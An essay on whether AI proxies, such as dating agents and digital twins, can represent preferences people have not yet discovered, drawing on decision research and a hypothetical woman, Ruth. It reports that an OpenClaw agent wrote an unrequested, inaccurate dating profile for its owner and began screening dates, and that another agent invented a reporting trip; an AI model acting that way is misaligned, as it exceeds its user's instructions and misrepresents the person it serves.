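# Whether AI proxies can represent preferences people have not yet discovered in themselves

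## What an AI proxy acts on and four ways a preference can be missing

An AI proxy is a model that makes or filters choices for a person without asking about each one. It works from a stored profile of the person's statements, past choices, and whatever software has inferred from them. Some preferences are missing from any such profile because the person has kept them quiet, has not noticed them, or does not have them yet. People who recognise their sexual orientation late are the clearest example. Whether a proxy can still represent a missing preference depends on what the profile contains and why the preference is missing.

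An early case came from MoltMatch, a dating site on which AI agents swipe, match and send messages for their owners. In February 2026, The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting*, a story from the news agency AFP, described the experience of Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. Luo had set up an agent with OpenClaw, an AI tool that does tasks such as sending e-mail and shopping online, and told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent wrote him a MoltMatch profile he had not asked for and began screening dates. The profile described him as someone who builds custom AI tools for people who mention a problem and takes them on midnight rides to see the city. Luo said that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". He had no match when The Star's *Hot bots* (2026)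 ran the same story.

AFP did not report what material the agent had used, so it is hard to tell whether the agent misread Luo or mostly made the profile up. Either way, he could see that the profile was wrong. But he would not have noticed if it had left out something he had yet to discover about himself.

Most people who use AI for dating don't go nearly this far. They most commonly have a chatbot draft messages or interpret replies, according to an Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). The sender still sees a drafted message before it goes out, a step that a proxy removes.

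*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses the term more narrowly. It contrasts proxy agents, which represent their users and should copy their attitudes to risk, with off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk are set or tightly limited by developers. One of its examples shows how a correct profile can still be incomplete. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre old one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new place and are sure of one at the old place. Trying the new place therefore has the higher expected value for each of them. Nate tries it, but Kate books the old one because she minds the risk more. An assistant that knew Kate's favourite restaurants perfectly but not her attitude to risk would choose wrongly for her.

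### What current profiles hold

General assistants now build the record as people use them. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The user can see and correct a summary, which may omit some of what the model uses. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete it in each place it is stored.

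OpenAI has worked to keep the record current. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites memories, so that a trip to Singapore in July moves into the past tense once it is over. On OpenAI's own tests, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. That is a real gain, but adherence here means that an answer fits what the user said earlier, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, not that she still wants what she said she wanted. A calendar is enough to work out that a trip has ended, but no date in a chat history shows when someone's attractions changed.

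Claude saves memories by topic as the user chats. By default, it stores nothing on health, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The list doesn't name sexual orientation, which presumably falls under the last phrase. A user can switch these topics on, and Claude then saves them only from that day forward, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. But the default memory does cover the people in a user's life, so a woman who often mentions her boyfriend may leave a fair amount of evidence about her orientation even with the sensitive setting off.

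OpenClaw, the tool Luo used, keeps everything in plain text files that the owner can open and edit. According to OpenClaw, the model retains only what is saved to disk. An earlier form, OpenClaw's *USER template*, had free-text space for what the person cares about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh. The current rules, in OpenClaw's *User model*, include examples from July 2026, so they postdate Luo's case. They replace such notes with commands that open with a word like "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", each with a date and a status of active or superseded. When a preference changes, the agent marks the old entry as superseded and puts the new one beside it. OpenClaw's stated reason is that systems tested on a benchmark named HorizonBench often went back to a user's first stated preference after the user had changed it.

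Recording a preference as a command works well for how someone likes to receive progress updates, but it seems a poor fit for romantic preferences. The command "Show her only men" can become wrong, and it leaves out the remark that someone would need to reconsider it. The entry "At 25 she said she was straight" keeps that remark and stays true whatever happens next.

The remark may survive in the agent's daily notes, but under OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a note moves into long-term memory only if it meets thresholds on measures such as how often the agent has recalled it and whether it recurs over several days. These thresholds are useful because most of what an always-on agent writes down is junk, but they also make rare, odd remarks less likely to reach long-term memory. If someone says one hesitant thing about a friend, the agent will probably be able to find the note only by searching,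 and the search ranking halves a note's weight every 30 days.

Dating services collect more intimate material. Tinder's matching feature, Chemistry, combines profile information, one-time answers to questions, activity in the app and, for users who agree, patterns from their photos, according to eWeek's *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches*. IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* reports that a companion feature, Learning Mode, keeps adjusting recommendations to the user's behaviour. The photo scan looks for themes such as travel or pets and suggests interests the user might add to their profile. In *Photo Insights*, Tinder warns that suggestions may touch on religious, political or other sensitive themes and that the scan may misinterpret "a lifestyle theme". Nothing appears on the visible profile unless the user adds it, but Tinder also uses the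 insights to personalise the service and connect people, so a wrong inference can affect the user even if they never add it.

Newer services rely on interviews. Hindustan Times' *Cheat code* describes several, mostly Indian. Clients of Romeo & Juliet talk to an AI for five minutes about their weekend and how they handle conflict, then list their non-negotiables. Knot.Dating runs a 15-minute call and considers tone and speed of speech. Flutrr lets a client's AI avatar chat with the avatars of possible partners, which makes it a proxy in the full sense. Vinit Sarode, a co-founder of the matchmaking app Wavelength, told the paper that most people do not know what they want from a relationship or what kind of partner they need. If he is right, most clients cannot accurately describe what they want in an interview. Urvashi Gormat, a Wavelength user, had received more than 30 suggestions and said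 they matched everything on her list, but she had not found anyone.

### Statements, choices and the parts of orientation

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, which depends heavily on assumptions about their options, what they knew and what they had to give up. Ruth, a hypothetical woman, calls herself straight at 25, sets her dating app to show men, and lets an assistant store this information. At 32 she has a female partner.

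At 25, Ruth's statements and choices agree, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than the two a proxy might count. Her own setting meant she saw only men, so her swipes rank some men above others and give almost no information about how she would have responded to women. A feature that learns from behaviour has the same limit.

"Straight" is also only one of several things a profile might record. Attraction is whom Ruth is drawn to, behaviour is whom she dates or sleeps with, and sexual identity is the label she gives her orientation. *The Social Organization of Sexuality* (Laumann et al., 1994) measured desire, behaviour and identity separately in a national survey of American adults, and many of those who reported some same-sex desire reported neither same-sex partners nor a gay or bisexual identity. So a profile that lists "straight" and three ex-boyfriends contains Ruth's identity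 and part of her behaviour at 25, and a proxy would have to guess her attractions from these. Having a female partner at 32 is also behaviour, and Ruth might now call herself lesbian, bisexual, straight with one exception, or nothing in particular. Surveys can measure how often people's labels change over such a span, but it is much harder to find out why any one person's label changed.

### Four gaps behind the same profile

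Suppose first that Ruth already knows at 25 that she is attracted to women and keeps it from everyone, including her assistant. This preference is withheld, not undiscovered, and a proxy's guess about it is correct if it matches what she would say today in confidence. Anthropic lets users keep chats out of Claude's memory by using incognito mode, and OpenAI offers temporary chats in ChatGPT for the same purpose, so Ruth may have told an app that she is attracted to women while its memory still lists her as straight. Even a correct guess can do harm, because a proxy that acts on it may expose what she chose to keep private.

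An unrecognised preference already affects what Ruth feels or does, but she does not acknowledge it. For example, she might rearrange her week around one friend and put it down to admiration. Whether the guess is correct depends on what is true of her at 25. Her honest denial is fairly good evidence against it, but she could be mistaken. She could also be mistaken at 32, when she says "I think I always knew". She may be remembering accurately, or she may be reading her present life back into her twenties.

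With an untried preference, nothing in Ruth's feelings at 25 points towards women, but she would find that she wanted a woman if she came to know one in the right circumstances. The proxy has to guess both what she would feel and in which circumstances she would feel it. Ruth might fall for a colleague after working beside her for two years, but feel nothing when looking at forty faces on a phone. Nobody can check the guess unless Ruth actually meets a woman, and a proxy that filters out women prevents that meeting.

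The preference may also be unformed. At 25 Ruth has neither an attraction to women nor a settled readiness for it, and she may or may not develop one over the next seven years. A proxy that concludes at 25 that Ruth wants women is wrong, even though she later has a female partner. It can at most give a forecast, such as a 5% chance that she will have a female partner by 32. A researcher couldn't tell from Ruth's life alone whether 5% was right, and would have to check whether about one in twenty of the many women given that forecast had a female partner by 32. If the proxy introduces Ruth only to men, it also helps bring about the future it predicted.

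Ruth's profile at 25 and her partner at 32 are the same in all four stories. Anyone who concludes in hindsight that the proxy should have known her preference is assuming it was withheld or unrecognised, because only in those cases did the preference exist when she was 25. If it was untried, a proxy can help most by widening the set of people Ruth meets. A confident guess about an unformed preference is a mistake even if it later comes true.

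### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A proxy that guesses at any of this is working with weak evidence, and what weak evidence is worth depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has a trait before anyone looks at an individual. Bayes' rule combines the two. If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* the evidence, then

$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{P(E|H)\,P(H) + P(E|\text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

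Here *P(H)* is the base rate, and *P(E|H)* is how often the evidence appears among people for whom the hypothesis is true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 women who call themselves straight at 25 have a female partner by 32, and that some pattern appears in the data of 60% of those 50 women and 10% of the other 950. That is 30 women from the first group and 95 from the second. Although the pattern is six times as common in the group a proxy is looking for, only 30 of the 125 women who show it, or 24%, go on to have a female partner.

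With the same numbers, a proxy that ignored the pattern and predicted "no female partner" for everyone would be right 95% of the time but would miss every woman in Ruth's position. An accuracy figure therefore means little here without the base rate. That base rate must also be for the outcome being predicted. The share of women who already feel some attraction to women at 25 differs from the share who will have a female partner at 32, so a proxy that uses one for the other will start from the wrong estimate.

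### Are preferences found or made?

All of this assumes that, at least when a preference is unrecognised or untried, there is a fact about what the person prefers for a guess to match. Economists and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether such a fact exists.

Charles Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but have to learn what they are through practice and reflection. On this account, people's first choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and erratic, and so are poor measures of the preferences they already have. As they choose again, with real stakes and feedback, their choices settle down and come to express what they want.

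Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had come to a different view through gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their preference depended on the form of the question. The usual explanation is that people attend to the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price. Economists, including Plott, were suspicious. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), he and David Grether reran the experiment with real money and with controls that they expected to eliminate the effect, but it persisted. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people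 often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. He and Lichtenstein did not claim this of every preference, but had in mind unfamiliar options, conflicting goals, and feelings that a person has to turn into a number.

Plott's reply is, in effect, to wait and see what people choose once they have experience. But choices can settle down for more than one reason. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, had people bid in repeated auctions and found that bids tended to drift towards the prices the bidders had just seen. The bids became more orderly, but this hardly shows that the bidders were discovering what they had wanted all along. One could tell discovery from construction by giving similar people different experiences and checking whether they end up with the same preferences. That comparison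 can't be made with Ruth alone, because she has only one set of experiences between 25 and 32.

What counts as accurate depends on whether people discover their preferences or construct them. If Ruth discovers hers, her answers at 25 and 32 are two measurements of the same preferences, and the later one is probably better. A proxy is then accurate when it matches what she would settle on after enough experience, and it could in principle do better than her own answer at 25. If she constructs her preferences, accuracy always depends on how she is asked. A proxy can be accurate about what she would tick on a form at 25 or about whom she would choose at a party, and these may differ without either being her one true preference. The proxy's introductions would also help shape her preferences, so it could not be judged as if it were only an observer.

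The evidence on both sides comes largely from studies of bets and prices, so applying it to love is risky. Still, the two accounts seem to fit different parts of Ruth's profile. Attraction can affect someone before she has a word for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she constructed it when asked. Her label seems more constructed, since several labels might fit the same attractions and her choice will depend partly on the words her friends use. What she wants from a partner in daily life may well be constructed too, at least until she has lived with one. A developer who claims that a dating proxy is 80% accurate should therefore have to say whether that figure applies to attractions, labels or what people want from a partner, and at what age.

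## What people say they want and what their choices show

An AI proxy can learn about a person from what she says or from what she does. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which is the better guide. They used choices between gambles, where a researcher can easily check a proxy's guess against what the person picks.

### Choices against written instructions

The 267 U.S. adults in the final sample each chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Next they made 13 similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. For each person, one agent was given the first 13 choices and another was given only the instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. People's bonuses depended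 partly on what the agents chose, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

The agent given the 13 choices matched 74% of the new ones, against 71% for the agent given the instructions. The difference is statistically significant but small. An agent given no information about the person matched 65%, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. A standard economic model that estimated each person's risk aversion from the same choices reached 75%, which suggests that a more capable language model wouldn't have done much better with them.

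An agent that saw two of a person's past choices did as well as one given the instructions, but only if those choices were informative. In the easy pairs one gamble was clearly better, so nearly everyone picked it, and an agent that saw two of these choices reached only 68%. Two choices from the hard pairs worked as well as the instructions, as did two from pairs that the researchers had designed to catch a well-known inconsistency. Many people take a smaller sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but take a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so under standard theory the preference should stay the same. Among people who showed no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Both agents did worse for people who showed more reversals, and the drop was larger for the agent with the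 instructions.

Ellis and Huang think people's instructions did worse because people struggled to put their tastes into words. They had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent that followed these matched 73% of the new choices, about as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own averaged 239, so people's lack of effort may explain part of the difference. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, the model's instructions did no better than people's own.

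Users may not be good at deciding which kind of information their proxy should rely on. Their choices were the better guide for 46% of people and their instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When people had to pick one agent, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance. They mostly picked the agent they expected to do better, and their expectations were wrong.

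Developers also can't assume that a model will weigh the two kinds of evidence neutrally. When agents had both choices and instructions, and the two pointed to different gambles, a Claude agent followed the instructions 67% of the time and a GPT-5.4 agent did so 49% of the time. Two services could therefore act differently on the same stored profile.

All of this evidence concerns tastes for risk that people were already acting on. The new gambles resembled the old ones, everybody could see the prizes and the odds, and the average session lasted 27 minutes. Nobody had to discover whether they would like something unfamiliar, so even a perfect score would not show whether a proxy can represent an undiscovered preference. The scoring also counts whatever a person chose next as correct, which favors predictions based on past choices and would treat a habit the person regrets as a preference.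 Ellis and Huang acknowledge that temptation, or the wish to look good, can make people's statements differ from their choices, and that it may then be unclear what they truly prefer. Ruth's problem is different because her statements and choices agreed at 25, so either kind of agent would have kept showing her men.

### How well people know their own reasons

People may write poor instructions partly because they don't know what drives their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed experiments that had changed people's behavior and looked at what the same people said about their feelings. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. They told some people that the research was very important and told others little more than that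 the experimenter was curious. The second group learned better on the repeat and reacted less to the shocks physically, apparently because they had convinced themselves the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful.

In most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, behaviour changed and self-reports did not. They wrote to the researchers to ask how closely the two measures were correlated. Only three still had the data and could supply the correlation, which was close to zero in each case. This gap between behaviour and self-report looks rather like an unrecognised preference.

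Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their reactions from a theory about what usually causes such reactions, without observing the actual cause. On this account, their explanations are right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible. In the best-known demonstration (summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides), passers-by evaluated items of clothing laid out in a row. They heavily favoured the item on the far right, whichever it was. None mentioned its position when giving their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

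Memory may be no more reliable. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own views, which shifted their opinions, and then asked what they had thought a week earlier. People reported their new opinion as the one they had held all along. Ruth's "I think I always knew" could be the same mistake.

Later evidence only partly supports this work. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran an essay experiment in 39 laboratories. People who felt free to refuse the essay shifted their opinions no more than people who were told to write it, which goes against the standard explanation. However, people who wrote against their views still ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about a neutral topic, and the memory finding depends only on that shift.

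In a later experiment on attraction, reported in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials, and on roughly a quarter when the count included those who later said they had suspected something. Many gave reasons for the choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted that Nisbett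 and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

The experiment is better evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their choices than that they don't know whom they love or which sex attracts them. The choices had no consequences, and the faces belonged to strangers. A dating proxy that records "she likes women with earrings" because the user gave that as her reason may be recording something that played no part in her choice.

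*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper might accurately report how she decided, for example that she compared the fabrics and liked one best, without knowing that the item's position influenced her. That seems a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a proxy much, because the proxy needs to know the causes she can't see to predict what she will pick from a different row.

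In a more practical reply, *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. People detected the swap for 80% of those choices. A patient interview may therefore recover far more than a blank field asking "what are you looking for?" This is encouraging for matchmaking services that question their clients, although such an interview only recovers choices people have already made.

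### Predicting attraction before people meet

In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2008) asked 163 students what they wanted in a romantic partner, then looked at whom they liked at speed-dating events. Beforehand, the men put more weight on looks and the women put more weight on earning prospects. At the events, men and women responded to both traits in much the same way, and the traits a person had rated as most important did not predict whom that person liked.

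This left open whether a better method could find the pattern. Samantha Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, applied machine learning to two speed-dating studies with about 350 people in total. Participants answered more than 100 questionnaire measures of their traits and preferences before a series of four-minute dates. The researchers then split each person's desire for each date into parts:

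$$d_{ij} = \mu + a_i + p_j + r_{ij}$$

Here *d* is how much person *i* desires person *j*, and *μ* is the average across everyone. *a* is how much *i* tends to desire people in general, *p* is how much people in general desire *j*, and *r* is the remaining attraction particular to this pair. The models predicted between 4% and 18% of the variation in *a* and between 7% and 27% of the variation in *p*, but could not predict *r* at all.

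A matchmaker needs to predict *r*, the attraction specific to a pair. Showing clients the people everybody likes would raise their average interest, but those people can't date everybody. The models' failure to predict *r* doesn't prove that it is unpredictable in principle, because the samples were small and the models had only questionnaire data. A proxy with access to years of messages might do better. The study also included only dates between a man and a woman, so it couldn't test whether any of the 100 measures would have revealed same-sex attraction.

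Stated ideals can also be less informative than they seem. In *Negligible Evidence That People Desire Partners Who Uniquely Fit Their Ideals* (2020), Jehan Sparks and colleagues asked more than 700 people to name the three qualities they most wanted in a partner and then rate people they knew or had met on a blind date. Participants felt more desire for people who had their three qualities, but three qualities named by another participant predicted their desire about as well. If a client asks for someone kind, funny and intelligent and then likes a person who is all three, we may learn little about her in particular, because most people like those qualities. The finding may also explain why Urvashi Gormat, the Wavelength user, found nobody among suggestions that matched her list.

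The largest test, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2025), found more support for stated preferences. It studied 10,358 people in 43 countries, who evaluated partners more favourably when the partner's overall pattern across 35 traits matched their ideals. The standardised effect was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship. It fell to 0.11 after adjusting for qualities that most people want, and averaged only 0.04 for single traits. A stored list of what someone wants is therefore somewhat useful to a proxy, but any one item on it is very weak evidence for ruling people out. People, and women especially, also underestimated how much looks mattered to them.

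Prediction gets easier once people are in a relationship and can be asked about it. Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) pooled data on more than 11,000 couples in *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality Across 43 Longitudinal Couples Studies*. People's judgements of the relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, accounted for up to 45% of the differences in how satisfied they were at the start of the studies. A proxy choosing whom someone should meet has none of these judgements, because the two people haven't met yet.

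In 2026 Eastwick commented directly on proxies in Wired's *AI agents are coming for your dating life*. The article was about Pixel Societies, a prototype in which agents built on language models meet in a simulated world to find colleagues, friends or partners for their owners. According to Financiarul, a Romanian outlet that retold the article, the journalist's own agent had only a few questionnaire answers and social media links to work from. It talked in clichés about journalism and invented a reporting trip to Sweden. A few hundred people had tried the prototype, and their most common request was for agents to recommend romantic partners. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, understood the appeal and described online dating as a form of labour, as Hindi (2026) also reports in *Can AI improve your dating life?*.

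Eastwick was more doubtful. According to Financiarul, he said that the best predictors of compatibility are time spent together and whether there is a spark at the first meeting, and that hobbies and preferences predict it less well. He described compatibility as something two people grow by building a story together. For agent dating to work as advertised, he said, AI would have to uncover a hidden truth about compatibility that people have not yet identified themselves. If he is right that compatibility grows, there may be little hidden truth to uncover. Much of a couple's compatibility would still be unformed when their agents meet, so a proxy could introduce them but couldn't predict how the relationship would turn out.

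### Why choices need interpretation

People describe themselves imperfectly, and their stated ideals predict only weakly. A record of their choices can also mislead, because the same choice can come from different preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that takes this into account and was tested on imaginary people looking for lunch.

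One of them, Alice, sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If people always do what they most want, she prefers doughnuts, but then it's odd that she took the route to the café when there was a closer doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues explain her behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, a model in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A reward worth *U* that is *d* steps away counts as

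$$\frac{U}{1+kd}$$

where *k* sets how strongly the person discounts. With *k* at 1 and days as steps, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so Alice would take $100 today. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, because at that distance one more day hardly matters. In the same way, she prefers the café from far off and the doughnut shop once she is standing outside it.

The program models preferences, beliefs and temptation together. In one test, it was given three trips in which a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and it assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A version that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% favoured the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so they did not clearly agree. The test measures only whether the program's inferences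 match people's, because the person in the example was hypothetical and could not confirm the answer.

False beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences from choices. Someone who walks past a nearer doughnut shop may dislike it, or may not know it is open. In Ruth's case, a woman who assumes her friend could never be interested will not ask her out, and her record will look the same as if she didn't want to.

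Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how deep the problem goes. They call what a person wants her reward function, *R*. They call whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her mistakes and biases, her planner, *p*. Her behaviour, *π*, is then

$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer can't work out a person's preferences from behaviour alone, because any set of preferences could produce the same behaviour when paired with some planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Suppose a woman likes every man a dating app shows her. She may want men and act on it, she may want to avoid men and have a planner that always does the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing in particular and be swiping out of habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof of this result already assumes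 that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the second story, though absurd, is barely more complicated than the first. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. They also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person needs a much longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. The whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, but it means that simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the right explanation.

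This wouldn't matter if the proxy only had to predict choices. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares the problem to two theories in physics that will always make the same predictions, so that physicists could use either. But a proxy acts on the preferences it infers. If it adopted the reversed explanation, it would show the woman the people she least wanted to meet.

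People infer one another's preferences every day, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is possible because people share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from observed behaviour alone. Asking someone what they want doesn't solve this problem, because the answer is also behaviour. A proxy has to assume that the person is honest and knows what they want.

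With suitable assumptions, choices can be very informative about preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If she wants to minimize the expected harm from her mistakes, she will treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least some threshold *c*, which depends on how bad she thinks it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing a sick one. An observer who sees her decisions in enough borderline cases can work out *c*. If every case is obvious, the observer learns nothing about *c*, because doctors with different priorities would make the same decisions.

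Laidlaw and Russell extended the result to some doctors who decide imperfectly, but the observer still has to know the probabilities and have a model of how the doctor falls short. Their finding fits the gambling experiment, where the agents learned little from the easy pairs, and Ruth's dating app, which showed her only men.

### The same ten partners, two conclusions

These assumptions can have a very large effect. Suppose a woman has had ten partners, all men, and 5% of women like her are attracted to both sexes. For simplicity, we can ignore women attracted only to women and assume that a straight woman's partners are always men.

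Suppose first that dating women would carry a heavy social cost where she lives, with family and friends likely to object, so that 80% of bisexual women with ten partners would have had only men. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{both sexes}\,|\,\text{ten men}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.04$$

The estimate has barely moved, from 5% to about 4%. Now suppose a bisexual woman would have chosen freely and been equally likely to end up with a man or a woman each time. The chance of ten men in a row would be 0.5^10, or about 0.001. Using that in place of 0.8 gives a probability of about 0.005%, or roughly one in 19,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 800, even though they are based on the same record.

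Neither assumption is especially realistic. Even with no social pressure, a bisexual woman will usually meet more men than women who might be interested in her, because most women are straight. If each partner had a 90% chance of being a man for that reason alone, the probability would be about 1.8%.

The difference matters when a proxy decides whether to leave women out of its suggestions. At 0.005% the filter looks harmless, but at 4% it would be wrong for one in 25 women with this record. A longer record of the same kind may not help. After 20 male partners, the free-choice assumption gives a probability of about one in 20 million that a woman is bisexual, but if social pressure keeps 80% of bisexual women to men for that long too, the probability is still 4%. A developer can't tell from the woman's own history which figure is right, and would need to know how often bisexual women in her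 circumstances have only male partners.

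## How well models built from a profile predict the person

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by predicting what a person will say without first working out what she wants. This is the idea behind a digital twin, a language model that receives detailed data on one person and answers new questions as that person would. Most twins are research tools that stand in for people in surveys, but *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) also lists negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the possible uses. Twins are a good test of how much a model can learn about someone from a rich profile, because researchers can ask the twin and the person the same question and compare the answers.

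### How researchers build and score a twin

The twins in that study were built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans. Each person answered over 500 questions, which took about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions were from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, attitudes to money and risk, well-known biases in judgement, and what people would pay for things.

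To make a twin, the researchers paste the questions one person was asked and their answers, about 128,000 characters in total, into the model's prompt without changing the model itself. They add a new survey with the answers removed and instruct the model to fill it in as that person would. A program checks that every answer is there and within range, and runs the request again if not. The person fills in the same survey, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

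In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built earlier twins by interviewing 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each and giving a language model the transcripts. The agents answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. They did better than agents that had only demographic details or a short paragraph the person had written, according to Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals' personalities with impressive accuracy*. Park and colleagues later updated the figure for interview agents to 83%, and reported 82% for agents built from surveys and 86% for agents built from both.

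These percentages are ratios:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's accuracy}}{\text{person's own accuracy on a retest}}$$

If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers after two weeks and her digital twin matches 68 of the 100, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%, although it got 32 answers wrong. The score is divided by 80 because nobody can expect a twin to match a person better than she matches herself. But the ratio can make a twin look better than it is, and it means little without the score that guessing would get.

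Peng and colleagues had two other concerns about the early results. Park's interview data are not public, so outsiders can't examine them. Both Park's study and the first test of Twin-2K-500 also used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data.

### The Columbia mega-study

To get around this, Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects including luxury goods, online privacy, hiring algorithms and misinformation. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers ran the same surveys on the participants' twins, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. The team preregistered the studies, the outcomes and the use of correlation as a measure, meaning that they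 recorded these plans before collecting the data. The accuracy comparisons below and the five distortions came from later, exploratory analysis, so they deserve a bit more caution.

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's, as a share of the scale:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the two answers}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Correlation instead measures whether people who gave higher answers than others have twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. The researchers calculated it separately for each outcome and then averaged the results.

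| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with the question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, only modestly above the 0.629 that random answers reach. Most of that improvement came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. Adding 14 facts about the person, such as age, sex, religion and income, helped a little, but adding the person's other 500 or so answers gave no significant further gain.

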